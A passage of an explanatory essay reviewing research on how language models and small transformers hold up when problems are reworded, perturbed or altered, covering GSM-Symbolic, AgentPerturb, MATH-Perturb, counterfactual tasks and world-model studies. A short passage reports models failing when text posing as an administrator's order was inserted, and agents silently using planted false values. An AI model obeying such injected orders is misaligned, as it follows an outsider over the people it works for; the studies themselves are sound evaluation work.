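Some edits also change the correct answer. A swap can turn Oliver's 58 kiwis on Saturday into 85, which changes the right answer from 190 to 217, but the marking scheme still counts 217 as wrong. Zhu and colleagues tested swaps on GSM8K questions that four open-weight models had answered correctly. The models failed 77% of the time when a set of swaps changed a number and 33% of the time when no number changed. The 33% still shows that those small models are fragile. But part of GPT-5.4's loss on GSM8K, which was 15 points with swaps and 23 with both swaps and reasoning, may come from questions whose correct answer had changed. Changed numbers cannot fully explain the model's losses, because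 the reasoning version also fell from 86% to 63% with wrong keys on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, where numbers seldom matter.

Across the two studies, which used different tasks and settings, GPT-5.4 coped well with text that looked like gibberish but contained all the original information, and less well with text that looked almost normal but had lost some of it. A model that works carefully can undo a reversible edit, but it cannot recover a number that the text no longer contains.

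*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* reused the 100 GSM-Symbolic problems and graded its edits on five levels of severity. Its author, Samira Golsefid, checked each edit and recorded the level it actually reached. She defined collapse as accuracy below 80% of a model's own score on the unedited questions. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did not collapse at any level of paraphrase, spelling noise, formatting changes, irrelevant sentences or extra padding. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences, and Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini collapsed at the second level of spelling noise.

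The two stronger models did not show the distraction effect from the kiwi problem on the same set of problems. Neither is still a frontier model, and newer ones probably do at least as well on material this easy. However, the performance of both collapsed at the highest level of conflicting instructions, where the added text was written to look like an order from an administrator. That is a different kind of failure, because the model must decide whom to obey as well as how to solve the problem.

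Golsefid's summary figures look much worse than this. o4-mini's accuracy across all types of edit fell from 98% on the unedited questions to 65% at level five. But these figures include questions that she deliberately made unanswerable, and o4-mini did very badly on the type of unanswerable question she placed at level five. Pooled results can therefore suggest that a model fails under heavy rewording when it has failed at a different task, such as recognizing unanswerable questions.

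### Agents that depend on their surroundings

Besides the question, agents rely on instructions, notes from earlier work and descriptions of the software they may use, and errors in any of these can affect many later steps. *AgentPerturb* altered one of these sources at a time by removing information, adding irrelevant information or replacing true information with false. It tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks: APEX-Agents, which contains professional work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon, which contains long tasks in ordinary software. Each task had 12 altered versions.

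Performance fell for all ten models on both benchmarks, by an average of 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. The losses varied widely, as can be seen in these five models.

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean → altered | Relative loss | Toolathlon, clean → altered | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
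| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |

On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score of all ten models when inputs were clean, but its score also fell the most when they were imperfect. Someone choosing an agent by its clean score would have picked the least robust one.

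Many of these edits keep the goal of the task but change what the agent has been told, so they test more than robustness in the strict sense. For example, the agent may have to ask for a figure missing from an instruction, or notice and check a false figure in a file. Adding irrelevant information comes closest to a meaning-preserving edit, and it was the most damaging type of change on APEX-Agents among the five models with a detailed breakdown. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did the most damage.

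*AgentPerturb* also reviews 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded at the clean task and failed at the altered one. In 27 of them the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and it never suggested in any of the 30 that someone had altered its inputs. Most often it accepted a false value and used it through to the end. Subtle changes could also do more damage than obvious ones. For another model, Hunyuan-3-High, a misleading description of a tool lowered the success rate by 21.1 points, while removing a tool altogether lowered it by 5.3. A tool with a false description still runs without an error message, so the problem is harder to notice than a missing tool.

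In these cases the agent failed to check the information it was given, and a person who trusted a colleague's figures might make the same mistake. These failures still matter for general capability, because work outside a test often involves incomplete or mistaken information. But they are not evidence that the agent would fail if someone merely reworded the task.

### How to read a drop

A drop is easier to interpret when the same questions appear before and after the edit. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and 72 right after an edit (these figures are invented). If b questions went from right to wrong, c went from wrong to right, and n is the number of questions, the drop is (b − c)/n and its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is

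√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 12 and c = 4, the drop is 8 points and the standard error is 3.9 points, so luck is a fairly unlikely explanation. If the tester had used two different sets of 100 questions, the standard error would be about 6.0 points, and the same drop would be much weaker evidence that rewording hurt performance.

The two counts are also worth reporting separately. If 12 questions had gone from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, the drop would be zero even though the outcome changed on almost a quarter of the questions. Some of those changes would happen without any rewording, since models usually choose their words partly at random. Repeating the original questions shows how many changes happen this way. AgentPerturb ran each task only once, so a few of the 30 failures it examined may have been due to chance.

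Pairing each question with its edited version does not isolate the effect of rewording if the edited version is harder. For GSM-Symbolic, a tester could choose new numbers of the same size as the old ones. When adding typing errors, a tester could leave the numerals unchanged. For scrambled text, a tester could ask the model only to write out the decoded problem, to see how many of its failures occur before it attempts any mathematics.

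The meaning of a drop in accuracy also depends on the starting score. In the re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic, Phi-3-medium went from 91.0% to 88.2% and Mistral 7B from 38.0% to 33.0%. Mistral lost more points, but the odds of a right answer fell further for Phi-3-medium, to 0.56 times their earlier value compared with 0.67 for Mistral, because a few points near the top of the scale are a large share of the remaining errors. Neither drop was significant, but the example shows that ranking models by points lost can put them in the wrong order. A test can also be so easy for a strong model that an edit makes the problems harder for it without lowering its score.

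Relative loss has the opposite weakness: it is unstable when the clean score is low. GLM-5.2 lost 19.7 points on APEX-Agents and 8.9 on Toolathlon, but its relative loss was twice as large on Toolathlon. Its clean score on Toolathlon was 16.0, or four tasks out of 25. One fewer success on the clean tasks would have made the relative loss 41%, and one more would have made it 65%. Looking at both scores is safer than relying on any single measure of the difference.

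Refusals need to be counted separately from wrong answers. Someone who wants to use Claude Opus 4.6 on scrambled text can reasonably treat a refusal as a failure, but it is almost no evidence about whether the model can do the mathematics. Scoring only the attempts doesn't fully solve this, because a model may refuse the most heavily scrambled problems and attempt the easier ones.

### What a small loss rules out

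Tests with new numbers are good evidence against pure recall, because a model that only recalled answers would get almost every GSM-Symbolic variant wrong. In the re-evaluation, the largest Gemma model got 87.6% of the variants and 90.0% of the originals right, so recall can explain very little of its success. Phi-2 fell from 60 points to 40, so perhaps a third of its successes on the originals depended on something specific to those questions. These are rough estimates, partly because a model may have memorised a question it could also have solved.

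The coverage explanation remains almost as plausible as before, because school word problems are so common in books and on websites that a model may have been trained on every kind in the set, with many different names and numbers.

Robustness also does not seem to be a single trait that a model has or lacks. AgentPerturb ranked the ten models by relative loss on each of two benchmarks and found that the rankings were almost unrelated. Kimi-K3 lost the least of any model on APEX-Agents but was in the middle of the group on Toolathlon. Some of this is noise, since each benchmark had 25 tasks, but the results give no support to the idea that robustness in one setting carries over to another.

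Harmless edits also cannot show whether a model notices when its usual method no longer applies. Some of Golsefid's unanswerable questions had an impossible premise. o4-mini, which had coped with every paraphrase, pointed out the impossible premise in fewer than one in ten of these questions and usually calculated an answer to the rest. To find out how common such failures are, testers have to change the problem itself, as MATH-Perturb does with competition mathematics.

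## Do models adapt when the problem itself changes?

A system can seem robust to a change only because it ignores the part of its input that changed. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found something close to this when they tested ten vision-language-action models, which control a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. In a simulated workspace, the arm had to do things like pick up a can of alphabet soup.

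Fei and colleagues changed one feature of the tasks at a time. The model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1% of the time with nothing changed, 81.5% with reworded instructions, 59.7% when the camera moved and 37.2% when the robot arm started in a different position. Across the ten models, rewording lowered success by an average of 25.3 points, a substantial loss but the second smallest among the seven types of change.

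To find out why, they deleted the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks, and its success fell clearly only on long tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task anyway. OpenVLA-OFT had apparently learned which movements went with which scene, so the wording made little difference. This does not apply equally to all ten models. The text clearly affected the older OpenVLA, which lost 49.7 points when the instructions were reworded.

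### Pairing harmless edits with edits that matter

A sound test therefore pairs an edit that should leave the answer unchanged with one that should change it. A system that solves the original problem but ignores the edits will be right after the first and wrong after the second. Averaging the two scores would still give that system 50%, so it is more informative to count the pairs in which a system gets both right.

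Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used such pairs to look for memorised answers. They gave 250 school arithmetic problems in 11 languages to three open-weight models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models sometimes found the right answer without writing out any reasoning, either by working it out internally or by remembering it. Liu and colleagues then edited those questions in two ways, first by paraphrasing and reordering the text while keeping every number, and second by changing a single number, which should make the old answer wrong.

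When the largest model could reason in writing, it answered 99% of the English paraphrases correctly and repeated the old answer to 20% of the questions with a changed number. Without written reasoning, the figures were 81% and 32%. A model relying only on recall would have repeated the old answer far more often. The 20% figure probably overestimates memorisation, because about a tenth of the changed questions had the same answer as before.

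When a number in the problem changed, the study checked only whether a model repeated the old answer, not whether it found the new one. In Swahili, the smallest model repeated the old answer 19% of the time when it reasoned in writing, less often than in English. But it got only 35% of the Swahili paraphrases right, so it was probably giving different wrong answers rather than adapting.

### When the old method stops working

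Changing a number in a math problem changes the answer but usually not the method. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes problems edited so that the original method no longer works. It starts from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a public collection from American school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each problem, a simple one that the original method still solves and a hard one that it doesn't. Both versions stay close to the original wording but have a new answer.

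In one of the original problems, ten people sit around a table and someone picks three at random to give a presentation. The chance that the three were sitting in consecutive seats is 1/12, because 10 of the 120 possible groups are consecutive. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. Three neighbours can present in six orders, two of which put the middle person second, so the answer is 1/12 × 2/6 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the other ten, it treated the condition as requiring only that all three sat together, and answered 1/12.

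All 18 models did worse on the hard versions than on the originals. These seven show the range (accuracy in %).

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version | Drop from simple to hard, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 12.9 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 20.8 |
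| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 21.5 |

The three best models did about as well on the simple versions as on the originals, so they were not relying on memorised answers. MetaMath-13B, a small maths model, probably was relying on them, since it solved 32.3% of the originals from MATH's training set but only 7.3% of their simple versions.

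The drop on the hard versions is more difficult to interpret, because many of them are harder to solve than the originals. The annotators raised the degree of polynomials, for example, or made numbers too large for a model to try every case. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the hard versions need more advanced skills, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that the edits make the problems more complex. A model could therefore fail even after noticing the change and dropping the old method.

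After reading 20 wrong answers, Huang and colleagues estimated that 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from holding on to the original problem. One original problem asked for every whole number that satisfied an equation, while the altered version asked for only the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts at the altered version, o1-mini gave the full list, 10 and 13, instead of just 10. Models more often overlooked or misread the changed condition than repeated an old solution word for word, which they almost never did.

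In another experiment, Huang and colleagues asked the same hard problems with and without first showing the models the original problem and its solution, so differences in difficulty can't explain the results. The example helped the models solve some problems, but they got others wrong that they had solved without it. For most models the two effects nearly cancelled out, leaving a gain of less than 5 points. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but the example seems to have done real harm as well as good, because a worked solution to a closely related problem should otherwise have helped more.

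### Arithmetic in base 9

The idea of changing the rules of a familiar task goes back at least to *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed a normally unstated assumption in each. One of these "counterfactual tasks" was adding two-digit numbers in a base other than ten.

In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9, each column carries at nine instead of ten. The right-hand column is 7 + 5, which makes one nine with three left over, so you write 3 and carry 1. The left-hand column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63. A model that has learned the general procedure for addition needs to change only the point at which it carries, while one that has learned only base-10 sums will answer 62.

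Reasoning step by step, GPT-4, then the strongest model, got 98.2% of these sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues checked that it understood the instruction by asking what number comes next in base 9, and it was right 90% of the time, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy.

Difficulty probably doesn't explain the lower score in base 9. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10, but GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16, which needs six extra digit symbols and a much larger table of sums. Programmers use base 16 all the time but have little use for base 9. A base's popularity predicted success better than its difficulty or its closeness to ten, as the coverage explanation would lead us to expect.

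Worked examples recovered much of the loss. With 16 of them, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, still below the 99.9% it scored in base 10 with the same help. In base 8, a single example raised its accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%. Either GPT-4 could learn the altered task from a few examples, or it could already do the task and the examples brought the ability out. In both cases, the original 38.6% is a poor measure of what it could do.

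The other tasks showed a similar pattern. When knights and bishops swapped starting places on a chessboard, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It could still state the new starting positions without error. Developers have since replaced all four models in the study, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. Results on the altered tasks were mostly better than chance, and models that were good at the usual version tended to be better at the altered one too, so Wu and colleagues did not conclude that the models were only reciting.

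### The dispute over letter strings

Wu and colleagues suspected that people might also do worse on altered tasks when short of time, but could adapt if given enough of it. Another dispute from the same period, about puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell had invented to test computer models of analogy, produced data on people. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? The usual answer is i j k m, because the last letter advances one place in the alphabet.

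In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 a new set of these puzzles and compared its performance with that of 57 undergraduates. They concluded that GPT-3, without having seen examples, could solve many kinds of analogy about as well as people.

Critics pointed out that the alphabet appears in its usual order in many texts. In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West shuffled the alphabet and lengthened some of the steps. They also gave the new puzzles to people, but only to confirm that the puzzles were reasonable, not to set a standard for GPT-3. Martha Lewis and Mitchell also used shuffled alphabets, and in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) they first checked whether the models could name the letter that follows a given one. Both pairs found that the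 models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and argued that the models' earlier success depended on puzzles resembling the training data.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the shuffled puzzles also test counting. The shuffled alphabet began x y l k w b f z t n. In that order, if x y l k becomes x y l w, then b f z t should become b f z n. To solve the puzzle, a model has to find each letter's place in an unfamiliar list, and language models of the time were bad at keeping count.

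They tested the explanation by letting GPT-4 write and run code, which it used mainly to look up the positions of letters. For comparison, 99 people worked on puzzles with steps of one letter and 97 others worked on puzzles with steps of two. People clearly beat GPT-4 without code but did not differ significantly from GPT-4 with code. Many of GPT-4's mistakes were reasonable, since 46% of them followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

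This is good evidence that GPT-4 could work out the rule in most of these puzzles, but weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length before answering, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. They also tested the version with code on just 120 puzzles, so they could have missed a moderate difference between its performance and people's.

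The critics were also partly right. GPT-4 needed help when the letters were no longer in their familiar order, so its results on ordinary puzzles must have depended partly on knowing the alphabet. People know the alphabet too, but they could follow the new order without writing a program. The results are consistent with a model that could find analogies but handled unfamiliar sequences poorly. Such a model would be less general than its scores on the ordinary puzzles suggested, though not for the reason the critics gave.

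### Newer models on unfamiliar material

In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, including GPT-5. They used 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. A typical problem gives some phrases in a language the pupils don't know, with translations, and asks them to work out the grammar and translate more. A model that has learned Welsh can translate it without solving the puzzle. Khouja and colleagues therefore changed the spelling of each language in a way that made its words unrecognisable but kept its grammatical patterns.

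A careless respelling can destroy the pattern that pupils are supposed to find. The Turkish ending that means "without" is -siz, -suz, -süz or -sız, depending on the last vowel of the word. After e or i, for instance, it is -siz. If the respelling separated vowels that belong together, the rule would be much harder to find. Khouja and colleagues therefore wrote a set of permitted changes for each problem by hand, and two medallists from the international olympiad confirmed on a sample that the same steps still led to the answer.

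The best models scored about 0.59 out of 1 on the original problems. GPT-5 had the top score on the respelled problems, 0.48, with 0.81 on the easiest level and about 0.31 on the hardest. Scores fell especially far for widely spoken languages, by an average of 0.59 on the Japanese and Finnish problems, as we would expect if models had been using their knowledge of the language. Recall of the problems cannot explain the whole effect, because scores fell by a comparable amount on five problems that the olympiad had not yet published online.

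Unfamiliar spelling might make the puzzles harder for anyone. To measure this, Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people either an original or a respelled problem, chosen at random from six fairly easy ones. People did 5.7 points worse on the respelled problems. On the same six, the models lost 8.6 points on average, but those trained to reason at length before answering lost 5.8, almost the same as people. Nobody knows whether reasoning models and people would also lose similar amounts on the harder problems, where the models do much worse.

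Here the drop mainly measures how much a model's knowledge of languages raised its original score. The respelled score better measures whether the model can work out an unfamiliar grammar, and GPT-5's 0.48 means it often can, though far from reliably.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, did something similar with facts. They took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. Then they replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept the new versions consistent so that, for example, the numbers of injured and dead still added up to the total casualties.

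Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the nine models tested, went from 95.7% on the real passages to 92.3% on the invented ones. On questions that required reasoning and had a new answer, it lost 7.8 points, and every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1. When the models failed these questions, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. They should have done so often if they had been answering from memory, so familiarity must have helped in some other way.

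Invented names may make a passage harder to follow. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, lost 8.0 points on the reasoning questions and 7.8 on questions whose answer the passage directly stated, so it may have had trouble finding the information rather than reasoning with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.1 points on the questions with a stated answer, less than half its loss on the reasoning questions, so its reasoning itself seems to have suffered. Asking GPT-OSS-20B to reason at greater length did not close its gap.

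### Missing ability or a harder task?

Comparing a model's loss with people's loss is one way to separate the two. If M₀ and M₁ are a model's scores before and after a change, and H₀ and H₁ are people's scores on the same items, the model's excess loss is

(M₀ − M₁) − (H₀ − H₁)

For the reasoning models on the six olympiad problems, the excess loss is 5.8 − 5.7, or 0.1 points. For all the models together it is 2.9. This comparison assumes that the change makes the task harder in the same way for models and people, which is often doubtful. Respelling Italian makes a problem much harder for a model that knows Italian, but no harder for a person who doesn't. An excess loss can then mean that the model had an advantage on the original problem, rather than a weakness on the changed one.

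Errors also help distinguish the explanations. If a task is just too hard, the wrong answers should vary rather than mostly repeat the old answer or follow the old method. On the hard versions in MATH-Perturb, o1-mini was wrong 21.5% of the time. If 40% of those errors came from reusing the original answer or method, they account for about 9 of the 16.5 points it lost, and ordinary difficulty accounts for the rest. But the 40% comes from so few answers that the true share could easily be 20% or 60%, which would be about 4 or 13 points.

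A third set of problems, as difficult as the hard versions but unlike any well-known problem, would give a firmer answer. If o1-mini also scored about 78% on those, difficulty alone could explain its drop on the hard versions. If it scored 90%, the hard versions' resemblance to familiar problems must have misled it. Testers could match the difficulty by giving both sets to mathematicians who had never seen the originals.

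## What does a narrow training distribution predict, and is it what happens?

Researchers who train small models on data they control can test the narrow-rule explanation directly. It predicts that a model's performance will hold up when problems change in ways that varied in its training examples, and drop when they change in other ways. Suppose someone trains a model on problems like the one about Oliver's kiwis, with thousands of names, fruits and numbers but never more than three steps. The model should be able to solve a similar problem about Amina's plums but fail at one with six steps. Improving it on three-step problems should not help much with six-step ones.

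### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. The models learned to predict the next direction without seeing a map of the 4,580 intersections.

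The researchers made three training sets. The first had only the shortest routes between pairs of points. The second had "noisy" shortest routes, which would be the shortest if some streets were longer or shorter than they are. The third had random walks through the city.

On new pairs of starting points and destinations, all three models gave valid routes at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-route model's answers were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one, and the model had to continue from there. The table gives the percentage of routes that stayed valid.

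| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The narrow-rule explanation predicts this pattern. A taxi on a shortest route is never off course, so models trained on such routes had no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. The random-walk model also had the most data, but neither the amount of data nor the size of the model seems to explain the difference. The noisy-route model was as large as the random-walk model, yet it handled detours no better than the shortest-route model, which had one-fourteenth as much data. The noisy-route model's training data included many routes, but only ones that a sensible driver might take.

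In the board game Othello, a model trained on championship games failed at once when researchers forced unexpected moves, while one trained on synthetic games played almost without error. Championship games are a narrow sample because experts avoid most of the positions that the rules allow.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model was very far from recovering the street map. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations for both, but it did so only half the time. The map they drew from the model's routes had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets.

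In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined that model's internal activity and found a nearly complete map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from this activity with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the activity to indicate a different intersection. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model chose the correct turn for the new location in more than half of the trials, so it was using the map to navigate.

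The model's failures came mostly from situations that were rare in training. Training rides began about 9 moves from the destination, while the rides used to draw the map typically began 32 moves away. Some of these were still at least 20 moves from the destination after 60 moves, a situation about 50 times as common in the test as in training. In that situation, the model's internal signal for the taxi's location weakened. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, so the pattern for a different intersection could then dominate, and the model chose a turn that was legal only at that other intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a severe detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

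The model failed where it had little training data, as the narrow-rule explanation predicts, but it had learned far more than a set of shortcuts. A weak location signal cannot fully explain the failures, because more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed after researchers supplied the true location.

Variety in the routes seems to have produced the map. In the noisy-route model, which was the same size, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 17.1% of intersections with the same accuracy. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that adding layers to the network also helped a great deal on this task, while widening the layers hardly helped. A deep, narrow network trained on random walks passed 77.5% of the severe detour tests with about one-seventeenth as many parameters as the original.

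### Planetary orbits

Detours put a model in new situations but leave its task the same. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite case, a new task in familiar situations. They trained a transformer to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. In systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions.

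Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits well, because he had found that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also answers other questions:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer had learned anything like this law by training it further on a small number of true forces and having it predict the rest. If it already represented masses and distances internally, a few examples should have been enough.

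The model's predictions were poor. The researchers took five samples of them and used a program to search for a formula that fit each one. The program found five different laws, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the program was run on predictions from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

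That comparison favours the simple method, because a planet's mass barely affects its own orbit and the transformer saw only positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two true forces from each test orbit in the extra training, so the model only had to learn how force changes with distance. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and again did not get Newton's law. This is fairly good evidence that the model learned to continue orbits without learning the physics behind them. It was trained on many different solar systems, but always on the same task.

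A smaller test used three commercial models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten numbers, and had to fill in the remaining 440. The numbers were forces, but the prompt did not say so. Most of the results were poor, even though the models' training data certainly included Newton's law of gravity. The test covered only five solar systems, and developers have since released much stronger models.

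Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) blame the orbit model's design more than its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and never fully did. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, its internal activity contained the measurements of the ellipse almost exactly, but the force only roughly. With two positions, it was the other way round.

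Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r(t) is the planet's position at time t and a(t) is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration. One that sees 100 can fit an ellipse and follow it, and this gave better predictions over long stretches, so the original task gave the network no reason to prefer Newton's method.

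Networks trained on the same orbits developed different internal models when they differed only in how far back their input went. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training, but they did not test this. Their problem was also easier, because the sun's mass was the same in every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Finding the force inside such a network does not show that the network would pass Vafa and colleagues' test.

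### Step-by-step reasoning on controlled data

Many people take the intermediate steps that language models write as a sign of reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this with models trained from scratch on two operations. One replaces each letter of a string with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write out the step in between.

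The models got every answer right on combinations in their training data. When that data included every combination except moving the first letter twice, they got 0.01% of problems with the missing combination right. They wrote the intermediate step correctly but gave the wrong final answer.

In another test, models that had only practised replacing letters and then moving one had to do the steps in the opposite order. They kept to the practised order, so all their written steps were wrong, but their final answers were all right because APPLE becomes CCYRN either way. Someone who checked only the answers would have concluded that the models could follow the new instruction. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four.

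Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a mathematical bound:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term for sampling error

B is the largest possible error on one example, and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. A bound of this kind limits how bad performance could be, without implying that it will be bad. For a combination that never appears in training, Δ is 1, so the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. The bound is therefore uninformative in the most important cases.

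Some of the experimental failures are also uninformative. In the most extreme test, models that had practised only one operation had to perform the other. They scored zero, but so would a person who had never learned what the second operation's name meant. Testing the combination missing from training is much more informative, because the models had practised both operations and only needed to combine them in a new way.

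Most of the early criticism was about size. In the first version of the paper, the network had four layers and represented each token with only 32 numbers. An anonymous commenter on the forum Tildes likened this to comparing human brains with fruit flies. Zhao and colleagues have since trained models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, and further trained two existing language models with 8 and 14 billion. All of them showed similar patterns, so small size alone does not explain the failures well.

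The lack of variety in the training data is a stronger objection. Training on only three combinations of two operations puts little pressure on a model with 3 billion parameters to learn each operation separately, since it can learn three procedures instead. In Zhao and colleagues' own results, the models quickly learned to handle a previously unseen combination when examples of it made up about 0.015% of the data in a further round of training. This suggests that they were already close to having the missing ability.

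In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke complains that people keep asking whether chain-of-thought reasoning is "really" reasoning, which he considers the least interesting question about it. It would indeed be more useful to know how many combinations a model must practise before it can handle the rest.

### How many tasks are enough?

Raventós and colleagues (2023) measured something close to this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They studied in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Each task was a hidden rule that turned some input numbers into an output, with a little noise added. The model saw several input-output pairs and had to predict the output for a new input.

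The researchers varied the number of different rules in training, but kept the total number of training sequences the same. With up to about 64 rules, the model did as well as possible on those rules but could not learn new ones. It behaved like a statistician who has a list of the training rules and estimates the hidden rule w as a weighted average:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₘwₘ

Here w₁ to wₘ are the training rules, and p₁ to pₘ are their probabilities given the examples in the prompt. Suppose there are only two training rules, "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5", and the true rule is "multiply by 3". After a few examples, nearly all the probability goes to "multiply by 2", because it fits them better. For an input of 10, the statistician predicts about 20, although the examples clearly indicate 30.

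When trained on more rules, the model began to learn new ones from the prompt. In a small version of the model, this change came at about 2,900 (2^11.5) rules. Above that number, its progress during training looked much like that of a model trained on unlimited rules.

This is strong evidence that variety can produce an ability to learn, because the amount of training stayed the same and each rule appeared less often as the number of rules grew. Chollet warned that developers can produce skill with unlimited data, but here the model gained an ability from a different mix of the same amount of data. However, the new rules were of the same mathematical type as the old ones, so the experiment does not show that the model could learn other types. We also can't infer from the figure of 2,900 how many kinds of task a language model would need.

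Zhao and colleagues' models had at most three combinations to learn from, so they resemble the low-variety models in this experiment. The two tasks differ too much to compare directly, but we would expect models trained on so little variety to fail even if more variety would have produced the missing ability.

### Go programs and photographs

The narrow-rule explanation also predicts that even a very strong system will be vulnerable in situations its training left out. Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture groups of stones, is a good test because the best programs are far stronger than any human and learn mainly by playing against themselves.

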